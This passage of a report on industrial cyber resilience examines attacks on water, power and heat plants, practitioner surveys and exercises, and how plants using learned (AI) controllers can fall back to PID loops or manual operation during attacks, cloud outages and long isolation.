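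### When the attack reaches the controllers

In November 2023, attackers linked to Iran took over a controller at a Pennsylvania booster station that regulates water pressure for two townships. The Municipal Water Authority of Aliquippa, which runs the station, disconnected the controller and operated the station by hand. Officials reported no known risk to the drinking water or its supply. CISA thought the attackers had probably exploited poor password security and a connection to the internet.

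The authority had lost a controller at only one small station, and a water network with some storage gives operators time to correct the pressure. A large chemical plant that lost all its controllers at once would need far more people, and they would have to react faster.

In September 2024, Arkansas City, Kansas, a town of about 12,000 people, switched its water treatment plant to manual operation after a cyberattack. The city described the switch as a precaution and said that the water was safe and service was uninterrupted. Its announcement did not identify the affected systems, so it is unclear whether the plant lost its controllers or staff turned off working automation that they no longer trusted. The second case would be a much easier test of manual fallback.

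#### The Polish heat and power plant

The clearest case of attackers stopping a plant's own controllers happened in Poland on the same day as the attacks on the wind and solar farms. The plant supplies heat to about 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026, traces the attackers' route from a wind farm's mobile router, through a private mobile network, to a plant controller that still had its default password.

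Over the next week or so, the attackers explored the plant's control network. On the morning of the attack, they put several Siemens controllers into stop mode and, according to staff, set a password that prevented anyone from restarting or reprogramming them. The steam turbine and the process water treatment system shut down.

According to CERT Polska, staff recovered by resetting the controllers to factory settings and loading backup copies of their programs, not by running the turbine by hand. The outage was short, and no customers lost heat or electricity. CERT Polska does not give the outage's exact length or cost, or explain what kept the heat flowing. The plant may have had other boilers in service, and the hot water already in a heating network can keep buildings warm for a while.

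The staff responded quickly, beginning the recovery at about 7:30 a.m. But they were lucky, because the attackers remained active in the network until about 10:10 and could have stopped the reloaded controllers again. The resets also erased the controllers' logs, and Siemens confirmed that nobody could recover them.

A larger Polish heat and power plant, with nearly half a million customers, did not have to switch to manual control. The attackers tried to spread software that would have destroyed data across its network, but the plant's security software detected and blocked it. The case therefore provides no evidence about how well the plant could have run by hand.

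### What made manual operation possible

The Ukrainian crews could restore power so quickly only because the substations had switches that worked independently of the control room. This led some American experts to argue for keeping such equipment. E&E News describes a paper by Michael Assante, Tim Roxey and Andy Bochman that proposed putting more people and non-programmable backup controls at the most important parts of the grid. One of the three authors recalled a worker called Fred, who used to sleep at a substation and change settings when told to.

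Cris Thomas, a strategist at a security company, called pursuing manual operation at the expense of cyber defences "a step backward". He wanted companies to apply better patches and write more secure software. That would reduce the number of successful attacks, but a patch doesn't help an operator whose workstation has already been wiped. The disagreement is about how to divide a limited budget, which should depend on how much harm a long stoppage would do. For example, a local switch on a town's main water pump is easier to justify than one on every valve in a factory.

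Local switches are useful only if people can reach them and know what to do. Hydro's former employees knew how the plants had worked with less automation, and the Ukrainian crews knew their substations. Marty Edwards, who led the US government's response team for industrial control systems, told E&E News that manual control is easier to maintain when a company's staff are in one small region than when they are scattered across several states.

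Paper records were most important where the attack had taken away information rather than control. A crew with a working extrusion press still needs to know the dimensions of the next customer's order. Similarly, operators in a blacked-out substation need an up-to-date diagram showing which breaker feeds which line. A printed copy survives ransomware but goes out of date, and an old diagram could lead a crew to energise the wrong line.

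The nature of the work probably mattered more than any of this. A crew member closes a breaker once and it stays closed. Pumping water at a steady rate also tolerates some error. No case describes a crew keeping a complicated, fast-changing process under manual control for weeks. Hydro's smelters are complicated, but the company's statements do not specify which tasks people did by hand, so they are not evidence that people replaced the smelters' control loops.

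### Attackers who expected a manual recovery

Unlike an ordinary breakdown, an attacker can study how a plant would recover and interfere with that recovery. E-ISAC estimates that the 2015 attackers had been inside the Ukrainian companies' networks for more than six months. Besides destroying the converters and wiping computers, they and later attackers obstructed recovery in several ways.

| Attack | What the attackers did | Effect on recovery |
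|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | Scheduled an outage of the backup power for a telephone system | Staff had trouble communicating |
| Ukraine, 2015 | Flooded a call centre with telephone calls | Customers could not report power cuts |
| Kyiv, 2016 | Tried to disable four protective relays | None, because the attempt failed |
| Polish farms and the smaller heat plant, 2025 | Changed the passwords and network addresses of communication devices | Staff could not easily reach the devices to repair them |
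| The smaller heat plant, 2025 | Locked the controllers with a password | Staff had to erase the controllers before reloading them |

The attempted attack on the protective relays in Kyiv is the most worrying. These relays detect faults, such as short circuits, and open a breaker before the current damages equipment. Idaho National Laboratory suggests that the attackers expected Ukrenergo to restore power by hand without a full view of the system, and wanted to make that unstable or unsafe. The security company Dragos also interprets the power cut as only a first step towards physical damage.

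This is a judgement about the attackers' intentions, but it fits what they did. If the attempt had succeeded, a fast manual restoration could have been worse than a slow one, because crews would have energised lines without protection. Ukrenergo's 75-minute recovery is evidence of skill, but it also depended on the attackers' failure. Crews need an independent way to check protective equipment before they restart anything, even when customers are waiting.

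CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* advises organisations to prepare plans for safe operation or shutdown that assume the control system is actively working against them. That is much harder to handle than a failed server. Under that assumption, operators should not rely on the plant's own screens to confirm that a breaker is open or a valve is closed, nor should they rely on a telephone system that shares the plant's network to coordinate crews.

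### The cases that nobody publishes

These cases probably make manual operation look more successful than it is. Suppose 100 plants try to run by hand after an attack, and half succeed. If 80% of the successful plants publish an account but only 20% of the others do, readers will see 40 successes and 10 failures. Manual operation will appear to work 80% of the time, although the true figure is 50%.

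Nobody knows how often manual operation fails after a cyberattack, but companies have good reasons to keep quiet about failures, including lawsuits, insurance claims and the risk of showing other attackers what worked. E-ISAC says it is extremely rare for victims to publish their internal logs. Hydro was unusually open, but even its statements give output by business area and don't describe what went wrong at individual plants.

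Some attacks go unrecorded because the victims mistake them for ordinary faults. Staff at the smaller Polish plant first blamed a contractor doing maintenance there, and reported the stoppage only for information. CERT Polska investigated because it knew of similar events elsewhere that day; otherwise, the stoppage might still be attributed to the contractor. Companies also often make the opposite error and blame malicious software for unrelated reliability problems. A team from the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training firm, wrote the E-ISAC report and was initially sceptical about the Ukrainian attack for that reason.

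Even the official investigations rely heavily on the victims' accounts. CISA's report on the 2015 attack is based on interviews with staff and managers, and the US team could not independently review the technical evidence. The interviews are probably reliable about the main events, since several organisations gave consistent accounts and members of the SANS team saw technical data. They are less reliable about near misses by the crews, which people may not have noticed or may prefer not to mention.

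BTW Media makes a related criticism of the admiring stories about Hydro, arguing that companies should treat manual fallback as "a measurable control with limits, not as a heroic mood". The published cases rarely include the measurements this would need, such as how many extra staff worked, for how many hours, how many errors they made, and when they would have had to stop.

The cases are therefore evidence that manual operation can work under certain conditions, but they are weaker evidence of how often it does. Failures such as the idle extrusion lines and Colonial's five-day stoppage are especially informative because so few are recorded.

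### What carries over to learned controllers

If a learned controller runs on a company's business network or in the cloud, an attack like the one on Hydro could disable it while the plant's PID loops keep working. The operators might easily hold the process steady but still lack information that the controller used to receive automatically. For example, the controller might have set the column's temperature based on that day's purity requirement. The operators would need that requirement on paper, along with a temperature known to meet it under conventional control.

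The Ukrainian recoveries are less applicable to a plant where the learned controller moves the valves itself. At the ENEOS column, where operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes, 60 days of manual control would mean about 5,800 rounds of adjustments. A crew that could close every breaker in a region within six hours might be unable to keep making those adjustments for 60 days. Surveys and exercises address endurance more directly than these cases do.

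Plants with learned controllers may also have fewer people with experience of manual operation. Hydro could call on former employees because its plants had once run with less automation. A plant that has used a learned controller since it opened would have no such former employees. Its managers would have to build the experience through regular practice and write down procedures that nobody there had needed before.

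The Polish heat plant shows the value of backups that attackers cannot change, but operators of a plant with a learned controller also need to check what their backups contain. If the saved program for the steam valve only passes on the learned controller's commands, reloading it will not give the operators a working loop. The backup should include a complete PID loop, tuned for the valve now installed, with a safe setpoint. Staff should also cut off the attackers' access to the controllers before loading it.

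A factory reset would also erase the PID loop's integral term, and there might be no trustworthy last command to match. An operator would first have to bring the column to a steady state by hand, using the gauges, and could then start the loop by back-calculation. At a plant with dozens of loops, the pressure and level loops should be working before anyone tries to control the composition.

The learned controller should probably be the last part restored. After the 2015 attack, the Ukrainian companies needed months to trust relatively simple remote controls again. A learned controller also has a model file, which an attacker could have altered in ways that are hard to find by inspection, and training data, which may include readings from the attack. The plant could be back in production within hours but have to run without the learned controller for months. Its managers should plan for the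 extra steam, staff and maintenance needed during that time.

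## Surveys and exercises on how long plants can run by hand

Ukrainian crews ran their substations by hand for more than two months after the 2015 attack. Most plants have never had to find out how long they could run this way, so the evidence about them comes from staff surveys and exercises.

### What practitioners expect

For its ninth annual survey of industrial security, SANS (2026) asked 696 practitioners whether their critical processes could sustain safe production in manual mode for more than 48 hours, without central SCADA or DCS control. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 15% said they were fully capable and 34% partially capable, while 40% did not know. The remaining 11% presumably thought they could not.

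So many respondents answered "don't know" that the true share of capable plants could be anywhere from 15%, if none of them work at capable plants, to 55%, if all of them do. "Partially capable" is also vague. It could describe a plant that can run at half its normal output for a week or one that can run at full output for a day.

Zorz describes the respondents as the people who would run the manual controls, but Muncaster (2026), in *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds*, calls them IT and security professionals. If Muncaster is right, many respondents would be guessing about other people's skills, and some of the 40% may work at plants whose operators know the answer.

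*Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* (Hinton, 2026) reports that seven vendors sponsored the survey and that several of them sell tools for monitoring industrial networks. Claroty, one of the sponsors, lists the 40% among the top takeaways on its page *SANS 2026 State of ICS/OT Security Survey Insights* (2026). The sponsors benefit from worrying results, though that doesn't make the answers wrong.

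The survey question also describes a harder situation than losing a learned controller. A column that falls back to PID loops still has its DCS, and probably far more than 15% of plants could run that way. The survey is more relevant to an attack that disables both the learned controller and the DCS, or to a column like the one at ENEOS, where a person takes over from the learned controller even when the DCS works.

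### Why security chiefs are more confident

In a separate survey, SANS asked senior executives, mostly heads of security, how operations would fare if their company's business IT were fully compromised. Of those who answered, 38% expected to continue indefinitely on isolated control systems and 62% expected to continue for a time on manual controls. None expected degradation or a halt.

The two groups' answers may be compatible, because the questions were different. The executives were asked about losing business computers, as Hydro did, and the practitioners about losing central control, as the Ukrainian companies did. A plant that could run by hand for only 24 hours would also fit the executives' phrase "for a time" but fail the practitioners' 48-hour test.

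Still, it is surprising that no one was pessimistic. Practitioners reported that 72% of the past year's incidents involved downtime for a facility or system, and several of Hydro's plants stopped even though the attack was on business systems.

SANS says the sample of executives was smaller but does not give its size. The percentages would fit about two dozen people (for example, 8 of 21 is 38% and 13 of 21 is 62%), but they would also fit larger samples. If 21 executives were chosen at random and none expected a halt, up to about 13% of all such executives could still expect one (at 95% confidence).

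### Who takes part in tests

The executives also said who must attend their discussion exercises on industrial incidents. Business IT security staff must attend in 83% of programmes and the industrial security team in 71%, but plant managers and frontline engineers and operators in only 58%. In the other 42%, a company could rehearse losing its control system without anyone who would have to run the process.

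Only 14% of the executives reported routine technical validation, such as searching control systems for intruders. Such testing might find a compromised controller but would not show whether anyone could take over from it.

In the main survey, 29% of respondents said their organisations test their resilience plans at least once a year, and 16% said they had never formally tested them. Only 16% had fully included industrial systems in their plans for business continuity and disaster recovery.

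Many organisations also depend on very few people. According to Zorz, 68% of respondents said losing one or two veteran employees would delay the response or create severe operational risk, and only 5% reported no such reliance. Muncaster says the question was about security and incident response, so some of these veterans may be security engineers rather than operators. In either case, if a plant needs two veterans and each is independently unreachable 15% of the time, at least one will be missing in 28% of emergencies.

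Plants also depend on their suppliers. SANS asked what would happen if the organisation's main automation vendor disappeared tomorrow. Hinton reports that 10% of respondents could operate indefinitely, while 58% would shut down or be unable to operate within a year. Most respondents thought that changing vendors would take at least a year. A learned controller from a different company adds a second vendor, but a plant with a good fallback should be able to keep running without that vendor.

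### Why estimated recovery times are weak evidence

SANS also asked how soon the most critical facility could recover from an attack that required manual operation or a complete rebuild of the control systems. Of the respondents, 27% said within a day, 25% said two to seven days, and 13% did not know, so at most 35% expected to need longer than a week.

The survey's incident data are less encouraging. Ransomware kept the facility or system down for 8 to 30 days in 31% of cases and for one to three months in another 11%, so at least 42% of these outages lasted more than a week. The comparison is rough, because it rests on only about 70 ransomware incidents and a company might restore its most critical facility first. But many of those incidents were probably easier to recover from than a complete rebuild. Hinton also cites a finding by the data-protection company Cohesity that real recoveries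 take about twice as long as planned.

People who have never tried a recovery have little basis for estimating how long one would take. They may know how long it takes to reload one controller but not how long it takes to find the right backup, bring in a contractor at night or check every valve before a restart. Even airline pilots, who flew regularly, overrated their own flying in Gillen's experiment.

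Organisations that test every year and have fully included industrial systems in their recovery plans were more optimistic, with 46% expecting to recover within a day. This group makes up at most 16% of the respondents, or about 111 people. Testing may have made them faster at recovering, or better-run companies may do more testing. Rehearsals could also increase confidence without improving performance. We can't rule out any of these explanations without timing actual recoveries.

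The previous year's survey has the same weakness. SANS (2025) found that organisations that included frontline technicians in exercises were nearly 1.7 times as likely to report strong readiness. Including them makes sense, but reported readiness is an opinion. Jason Christopher, who wrote the 2026 report, cautions against treating an untested assumption as a capability.

### What GridEx tests

The largest exercise with a recent public report is GridEx, which the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) and its information-sharing centre, E-ISAC, run every two years. In the part called Distributed Play, utilities respond from their own sites to simulated cyber and physical attacks. Senior leaders discuss the crisis in a separate Executive Tabletop. The real grid runs normally throughout.

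More than 370 organisations took part in GridEx VIII in November 2025, up nearly 50% from 2023, according to SecurityWeek. Participation by small and medium-sized utilities rose by 70%. Their involvement is useful because they may have few spare staff for manual operation, but attendance does not measure how long they could operate manually.

NERC released its lessons-learned report on 2 March 2026. The American Public Power Association says the report covers the scenario, participation figures, observations, recommendations and improvements planned for GridEx IX in 2027. The main findings Utility Dive describes are about drones. In one scenario, several drones targeted a switchyard at a nuclear power station and a transformer station. Participants said government agencies gave varying guidance on which laws applied and which detection technology was legal, and NERC asked the US and Canadian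 governments to clarify both.

A discussion exercise works well for finding this kind of problem, because a utility can discover that it lacks legal authority without touching any equipment. Utility Dive's account contains no results on manual operation, such as how many substations a utility could staff or for how long.

Natural gas and water organisations also joined GridEx VIII. But for water, the short periods of manual operation at Aliquippa and Arkansas City are better evidence about running by hand than the number of participants.

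Utilities can also choose simpler formats. Graham's *GridEx VIII* describes a ready-made slide deck for a tabletop discussion and a packaged version called GridEx-in-a-Box. North American grid rules require utilities to test their incident response plans at least every 15 months for more important systems and every 36 months for the rest. A tabletop exercise can count as the test, so a utility can comply without anyone operating a breaker by hand.

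### Talking about manual control and doing it

Suppose the staff at the distillation column discuss what they would do if the learned controller stopped. An operator says that the crew would set the steam valve by hand, and everyone agrees. Nobody discovers that the handwheel has seized, that the radio doesn't work beside the column or that the only person who remembers the right valve positions is on holiday. Different exercises would find different problems:

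| Exercise | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion | Unclear authority, conflicting plans, missing contacts | Whether anyone can control the column |
| Simulator session | Slow or wrong decisions, lost skill | Seized valves and poor radio reception |
| Walk-through at the equipment | Missing handwheels, unreadable gauges, travel time | Whether the crew can control a changing process |
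| Running the real column by hand | Fatigue, poor handovers, actual product quality | An attacker who interferes with the recovery |

A discussion costs little and is a sensible first step. Running the real column costs more and carries some risk, but it is the only one of the four that measures how long the crew can keep the process going. Muncaster reports that SANS recommends testing at least once a year with the operators who would run manual mode. However, a company could meet that recommendation by holding another discussion.

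### A proposed withdrawal test

The following test is a proposal based on these gaps, not an established standard. It would measure whether a plant is ready to run after losing its learned controller. The distillation column serves as the example, and the numbers are illustrative.

1. Engineers first check the fallback on a simulator and inspect the valves and gauges. The plant's safety systems stay in service throughout.
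2. A manager picks the date at random and tells only the people responsible for safety. If the crew knew in advance, the plant could bring in its best operators.
3. The column runs at normal load, at the operating point the learned controller has chosen. The manager records every postponement and the reason, because a plant that always waits for calm weather will get flattering results.
4. An engineer cuts the learned controller's link four hours before a shift change. An observer immediately tells the crew that this is a test, so that nobody calls the emergency services or shuts down another unit.
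5. The crew runs the column for just over 48 hours with the people on the normal rota. The one or two veterans whom everyone relies on are unavailable.
6. The learned controller stays off until the end, even if the column is running well.

With 12-hour shifts, the test would include four handovers, which would show whether each incoming operator can get up to date on the column's condition. At a column like the one at ENEOS, the crew would make 192 rounds of valve adjustments during the test. Running it once a year would raise the column's annual steam use by less than 0.4%.

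The plant should write down the pass criteria before the test, so that nobody can lower them afterwards:

| Measure | Example of a pass |
|---|---|
| Taking control | An operator or a working PID loop controls the steam valve within 5 minutes |
| Temperature | Never more than 3 degrees from the setpoint, and within 2 degrees after the first hour |
| Production | At least 80% of normal output, all within specification |
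| Shift change | The incoming operator can state the valve position, the last change and the reason for it |
| Staffing | Nobody outside the rota helps, and nobody works beyond normal hours |
| Safety | No safety trip and no missed critical alarm |

The observer ends the test if the temperature is more than 3 degrees off. If the deviation grows by 8% a minute, as in the earlier example, that leaves about six minutes before it reaches 5 degrees, the limit of recovery. The crew then cuts the feed, as it has already practised. It should not rely on the learned controller to bring the column back, because the controller may never have been trained on such a state. Ending the test early counts as a failure, but nobody should be punished for it, or observers will hesitate to stop.

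This version tests how a plant copes with losing a service. A plant that passes could later simulate a compromise, with the crew relying on local gauges instead of the control-room display. Both versions are too dangerous for some processes, such as a hospital's cooling plant or a reactor that can overheat within seconds. These would need a simulator test and a separate equipment check, which together provide weaker evidence of how long the plant can run by hand.

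A single pass is weak evidence, because a plant that would fail one test in five still has an 80% chance of passing any given test. Ruling out a failure rate that high with 95% confidence would take 14 passes in a row, and at one test a year, the crew and the column would change long before then. The plant should therefore also record how close it came to each limit. If the crew passed two years in a row but the largest temperature error after the first hour rose from 0.8 degrees to 1.7, managers should find out why before the third test.

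## Which plants can run when the AI service is cut off

The proposed withdrawal test lasts 48 hours, but several governments now advise operators of critical infrastructure to prepare for weeks or months without any outside connection. A learned controller that relies on such a connection would stop at once, and a plant with no working fallback would stop with it. A chemical works that can fall back on PID loops could lose its AI in the first minute and still run for three months.

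### Why attacks and outages tend to coincide

An ordinary cloud outage is unrelated to conditions at the plant. On 20 October 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, had a 15-hour outage that disrupted at least hundreds of companies, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Cloud Outage Exposes Corporate Risk of Vendor Dependency* (2025). If AWS had one such outage a year, it would be available 99.8% of the time. If outages and attacks were independent, the chance that the service would be down in any given hour of an attack on a plant would be about 1 in 580.

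A plant is more likely to lose its AI service during a cyberattack, partly because operators often respond by disconnecting their own networks. The attack may also be part of a wider conflict. Cybersecurity Dive quotes CISA's advice that in a conflict, operators should assume that telecommunications, internet, vendors and service providers "will be unreliable" and that attackers will have some access to the OT network. A provider's record of 99.8% availability in peacetime is a poor guide to whether the service will be available during an attack.

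Drone strikes have already cut off cloud services. Around the beginning of March 2026, they damaged three AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Many cloud customers protect themselves by using several "availability zones", separate data centres in one region that can back each other up. But the strikes disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates and impaired one in Bahrain, so the standard recovery plans failed, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again later that month, according to The Nation's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*.

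A plant can also lose its AI service when the cloud is working but the plant cannot reach it. On 8 July 2026, a nationwide outage at the Australian telephone company Telstra interrupted calls, data, card payments and some regional trains, according to iTnews' *ASD to critical infrastructure ops*. Emergency calls also failed. A crew that relied on mobile phones to coordinate manual control could have lost phone service and access to its AI at the same time.

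Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) point out in *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, that infrastructure and AI depend on each other, because AI needs electricity, water and telecommunications. Suppose a power company controls part of its grid with a model in a data centre that the same grid supplies. In a long blackout, the data centre's generators could run out of fuel, and the company would lose the model while it was still trying to restore power.

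A service can also disappear without any attack. Robert Lee, who runs the industrial security company Dragos, expects a correction in the AI market at some point. In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* (2026), he asks what would happen to a plant if an AI application or its data became unavailable overnight. A plant can wait for a cloud region to recover, but it could lose the service permanently if the vendor goes bankrupt.

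When many plants share a provider, they all fall back at the same time. If cooling plants that draw a combined 200 megawatts needed 10% to 15% more electricity, as the two chiller plants did, the grid would have to supply another 20 to 30 megawatts during a crisis. The plants would also compete for the same few engineers.

No public account appears to describe a plant losing a learned controller in any of these outages. The closest is Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *The Vulnerabilities of Connection*, which describes a Volkswagen platform on AWS that connects 43 factories and more than 1,200 AI applications for quality control and optimisation. The platform is evidence that manufacturers use the cloud heavily, but not that a factory stops without it.

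### Where the model runs

Engineers can put a learned controller in the vendor's cloud, on an on-site server outside the control network, or inside the control network. The table shows what each arrangement typically needs.

| What the controller needs | Vendor's cloud | Site server outside the control network | Inside the control network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurements and a path for commands | Internet or a private link | A link between the business and control networks | The control network only |
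| Logins, network addresses and certificates | The vendor's systems and the company's | Usually the company's business systems | Local systems, if engineers have built them |
| Licence | The vendor handles it | Perhaps a check with the vendor's server | Perhaps a check with the vendor's server |
| Correct time | Internet time services | The business network's clock | A local clock, if there is one |
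| Retraining | The vendor, using recent plant data | The vendor or local staff | Local staff, or someone who brings in new files |
| Likely first failure in isolation | The link, immediately | The link, immediately | A licence or certificate, after days or weeks |

An on-site server can depend on outside networks almost as much as a cloud service does. *CI Fortify* (2026), a guide from the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, lists services that control networks often share with business networks, including login directories, network name lookup, digital certificates, clocks, storage, and physical machines that host several virtual servers. If a learned controller shares a physical machine with the invoicing system, ransomware on that machine could disable both.

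Running the model inside the control network removes its need for an outside link, but some other dependencies fail only after a delay. A certificate that lasts 90 days and renews itself over the internet when 30 days remain will expire 30 to 90 days after the plant is isolated. A licence that must check in with the vendor every 30 days would fail within the first month.

Clock drift can also cause problems. If the controller's clock and the sensors' clock drift apart by 2 seconds a day, they differ by a minute after 30 days. A controller that rejects measurements more than a minute old could then start rejecting good readings.

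A 48-hour withdrawal test would find few of these problems. Engineers could move the clock forward three months on a separate copy of the system, which would reveal problems caused by expiry dates but not those caused by drift.

How long the controller can run without retraining depends on the process. Luo and colleagues retrained theirs every day, but a frozen model might work well for months on a column whose equipment and feed hardly change. Bringing in a new model is riskier while the plant is isolated, because someone would probably have to carry it in on removable media. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) warns that infected media are more dangerous during isolation, since the machines that scan them may not be getting updates either.

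A data diode, which lets data through in one direction only, could send the column's measurements out to the vendor. A cloud model could then still calculate setpoints but not apply them. Someone at the vendor could read the setpoints out over the telephone, and an operator could type them in, much as operators at ENEOS did for six months. This would help only if the telephones worked and nobody had tampered with the model.

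### The 2025 guidance on AI in industrial control

In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including CISA, published principles for using AI in operational technology. The agencies advise operators to ensure that any process using AI can revert to traditional automation or manual control. They also say operators should set thresholds for switching to non-AI systems, for example when the AI's performance or safety falls too low, and that safety and incident procedures should include ways to bypass or replace the AI.

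The agencies give no numbers for the thresholds, which is reasonable in guidance that covers everything from dams to traffic lights. For the column, an engineer might hand control to the PI loop if the temperature was more than 2 degrees off target for five minutes, or if the learned controller's valve signal differed from the PI loop's by more than 15 points. The second threshold could catch a bad command before the temperature moved. Neither would detect a controller that wasted steam while staying within both limits, so the plant would need a separate efficiency check.

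The guidance also warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. The agencies suggest training staff to check the AI's output against other sensors or their own senses, and writing clear procedures for when to intervene. Checking the output gives operators useful practice at spotting faults but not at setting the valves.

Some OT devices now have built-in AI that may need an internet connection, so a plant could come to depend on the internet just by replacing a worn-out controller. The agencies recommend that buyers ask vendors whether a product can work on site without continuous access to the vendor's cloud, and that they specify when the operator can disable its AI features.

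They also prefer designs that push data out of the control network without giving the AI persistent access to it. This suits a model that predicts when a pump will need maintenance. A cloud controller is harder to fit in because its commands have to enter the network, and an attacker could use the same path. If a model controls equipment, the advice therefore favours running it inside the plant.

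### CI Fortify and three months of isolation

CI Fortify is about networks rather than AI, but it is more specific about how long a plant should be able to run in isolation. In the first version, the Australian Signals Directorate (2025) encouraged operators to develop the ability to isolate their vital operational technology (OT) for three months while maintaining critical services, and to rebuild it completely. It warned that any automated process that crosses the isolation boundary would probably have to become manual. This would include a process run by a learned controller in the cloud, unless a conventional loop can take over.

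On 5 May 2026, CISA asked operators to plan for safe operation in isolation "for weeks to months". On 28 July, agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States issued detailed advice on how to isolate vital systems (Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, *Joint guidance on isolating vital systems*).

The three-month length is deliberate. Heidi Hutchison, an official at the Australian Signals Directorate, told iTnews that a company might manage without its billing system for a week or two, but that three months would force it to work out what it really needs. Similarly, a plant that loses its learned controller can absorb the extra steam use and overtime more easily for two weeks than for three months. On a column like the one at ENEOS, operators would have to make 8,640 rounds of manual adjustments over 90 days. In the SANS survey, only 15% of practitioners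 said they could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours.

The plant can run below full output for part or all of the period, which can make fallback much easier. CI Fortify's first steps include identifying critical customers, such as hospitals or military bases, and setting a minimum level of service for them. The ENEOS column needed about 67% more steam under manual control. If steam use is proportional to output, cutting output to 60% would bring steam use back to normal, because 1.67 × 0.6 is about 1. The lower output would also leave the steam valve more room to respond to disturbances.

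CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, said that energy and transport companies can choose to supply one customer rather than another, but that water systems are not designed to do this.

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends testing the isolation of all vital systems, because testing only some of them may miss dependencies. For example, if engineers isolated only the distillation column, it might pass the test because a server elsewhere in the plant was still supplying the time.

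#### What isolation cannot do

Some plants cannot fully isolate their systems. John Strand, who owns a security company, said in *New report urges stronger OT security* (The IT Nerd, 2026) that disconnecting some old systems would create serious operational problems. He called the usual recommendations good advice that operators needed 15 or 20 years ago, and complained that the people who write them often don't understand how such plants work.

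The directorate accepts part of this objection. It acknowledges that companies that depend on the internet or have widely spread sites may not be able to isolate their systems fully, and recommends stronger boundaries, encryption and the ability to rebuild quickly. CISA (2026) describes these alternatives as temporary and still considers physical isolation the best solution. Strand's objection is a good reason not to add new dependencies, and a company that cannot disconnect its thirty-year-old controllers can still choose not to connect a new learned controller to the cloud.

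#### What is voluntary

All of this guidance is voluntary. The 2025 principles state that they impose no requirements, and the July guide says that "must" refers to best practice rather than law. Hutchison's agency has no enforcement powers, so Australia's Department of Home Affairs would have to decide whether to make any of the guidance compulsory. Existing laws may still require some of the same measures.

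Voluntary guidance can still matter in court. Crowell & Moring's *CISA's "CI Fortify" Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, predicts that CI Fortify will raise expectations in future regulatory examinations, insurance disputes and lawsuits. The prediction is plausible, although the firm sells advice on these matters. A company that lost its water supply because a licence expired would struggle to argue that it had no warning, since CISA specifically advises operators to look for recovery procedures that depend on licensing servers.

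CISA has also started only the first few assessments of whether some operators can run in isolation. The regional offices that will do much of the work have lost many staff.

### A transmission company isolates in five steps

The July guide includes a five-step isolation plan for a fictitious electricity transmission company. The plan does not mention learned controllers, but suppose the company uses a learned controller to choose voltage targets for its substations every five minutes, to reduce the power lost in the lines. Suppose also that a conventional regulator at each substation keeps the voltage at the last target it received.

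| Step in the plan | Model in the vendor's cloud | Model on a site server outside OT | Model inside the control network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop remote workers from reaching OT | Keeps control; remote engineers cannot repair the OT end of the link | Keeps control; remote engineers can reach the server but not OT | Keeps control; loses remote support |
| 2. Stop on-site staff from reaching OT remotely | Keeps control; office staff cannot check the OT end | Keeps control; office staff cannot check the OT end | Keeps control; engineers must work from inside the control network |
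| 3. Cut all links between OT and other networks | Loses data and control | Loses data and control | Keeps control; loses weather forecasts and any shared logins, clock or licence |
| 4. Cut lower-priority links to other companies' OT | Already off | Already off | Keeps control; loses some measurements from neighbouring grids |
| 5. Isolate OT completely | Already off | Already off | Keeps control only if the company's own measurements are enough |

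Under this plan, a model on the site server loses control at the same step as one in the cloud, so moving it from the vendor's building to the company's own does not help. The model can keep control after step 3 only if it runs on the OT side of the boundary.

The company should hand over to conventional control before step 3. If it cuts the link without doing so, every regulator will hold its last target, and targets chosen at three in the morning, when demand is low, may be unsuitable by the evening peak. During steps 1 and 2, operators have time to move the substations gradually to the company's written targets and check that the voltages are acceptable. The directorate advises operators to define the trigger for each step in advance, and the handover could be part of the trigger for step 3.

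Step 4 is the most dangerous for a model inside the control network, because it keeps running with some of its data missing. If 400 megawatts normally flow in from a neighbouring grid and the software replaces the missing measurement of that flow with zero, the model may respond as if a major line had failed. Engineers should either train the model to work without those measurements or set the system to fall back when they are lost.

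By step 5, the model also needs reliable communication within the company. A transmission network may cover hundreds of kilometres, and some of its communication links may run over a telephone company's equipment. If those links fail, a model at the control centre cannot reach the substations, and the regulators again hold their last targets. Dedicated fibre would reduce this risk.

A model that can run through all five steps should not necessarily be left running. CISA assumes for planning purposes that attackers already have some access to the control network, so they may also have access to the model. Operators should treat the model like any other system that might be compromised, and have the conventional targets ready even if they never need them.

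### When fallback is what the attacker wants

An attacker can do harm without taking over the learned controller. If the fallback uses more energy or the operators are out of practice, forcing the plant to switch to it may be enough. The attacker could block the link to a cloud model, trigger false alarms, or push the process towards the switching threshold, as Al-Eryani describes. Lee reports that several groups have been mapping control loops at industrial sites and stealing configuration files and alarm data. Such files could show an attacker which reading makes a plant switch.

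Plants therefore have to decide how readily to withdraw the controller. Suppose an attacker who controls it would do damage H if operators left it running, and fallback costs F whether or not the alarm is genuine. If p is the probability that an attacker is in control, operators should withdraw when

p × H > F, or p > F / H

If fallback costs $20,000 in steam and lost production and the damage would cost $2 million, operators should withdraw the controller when the probability of damage from leaving it running is above 1%. If the crew is out of practice and has a 5% chance of causing an accident that also costs $2 million, the expected cost of fallback rises by $100,000 and the threshold rises to 6%. A well-practised crew can therefore withdraw the controller on weaker evidence, and an attacker gains less by forcing the crew to do so.

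The probability depends on how common attacks are as well as on how good the alarm is. Suppose an attack begins on one day in 10,000, and the alarm sounds on 90% of those days and on 1% of ordinary days. When it sounds, the probability of an attack is

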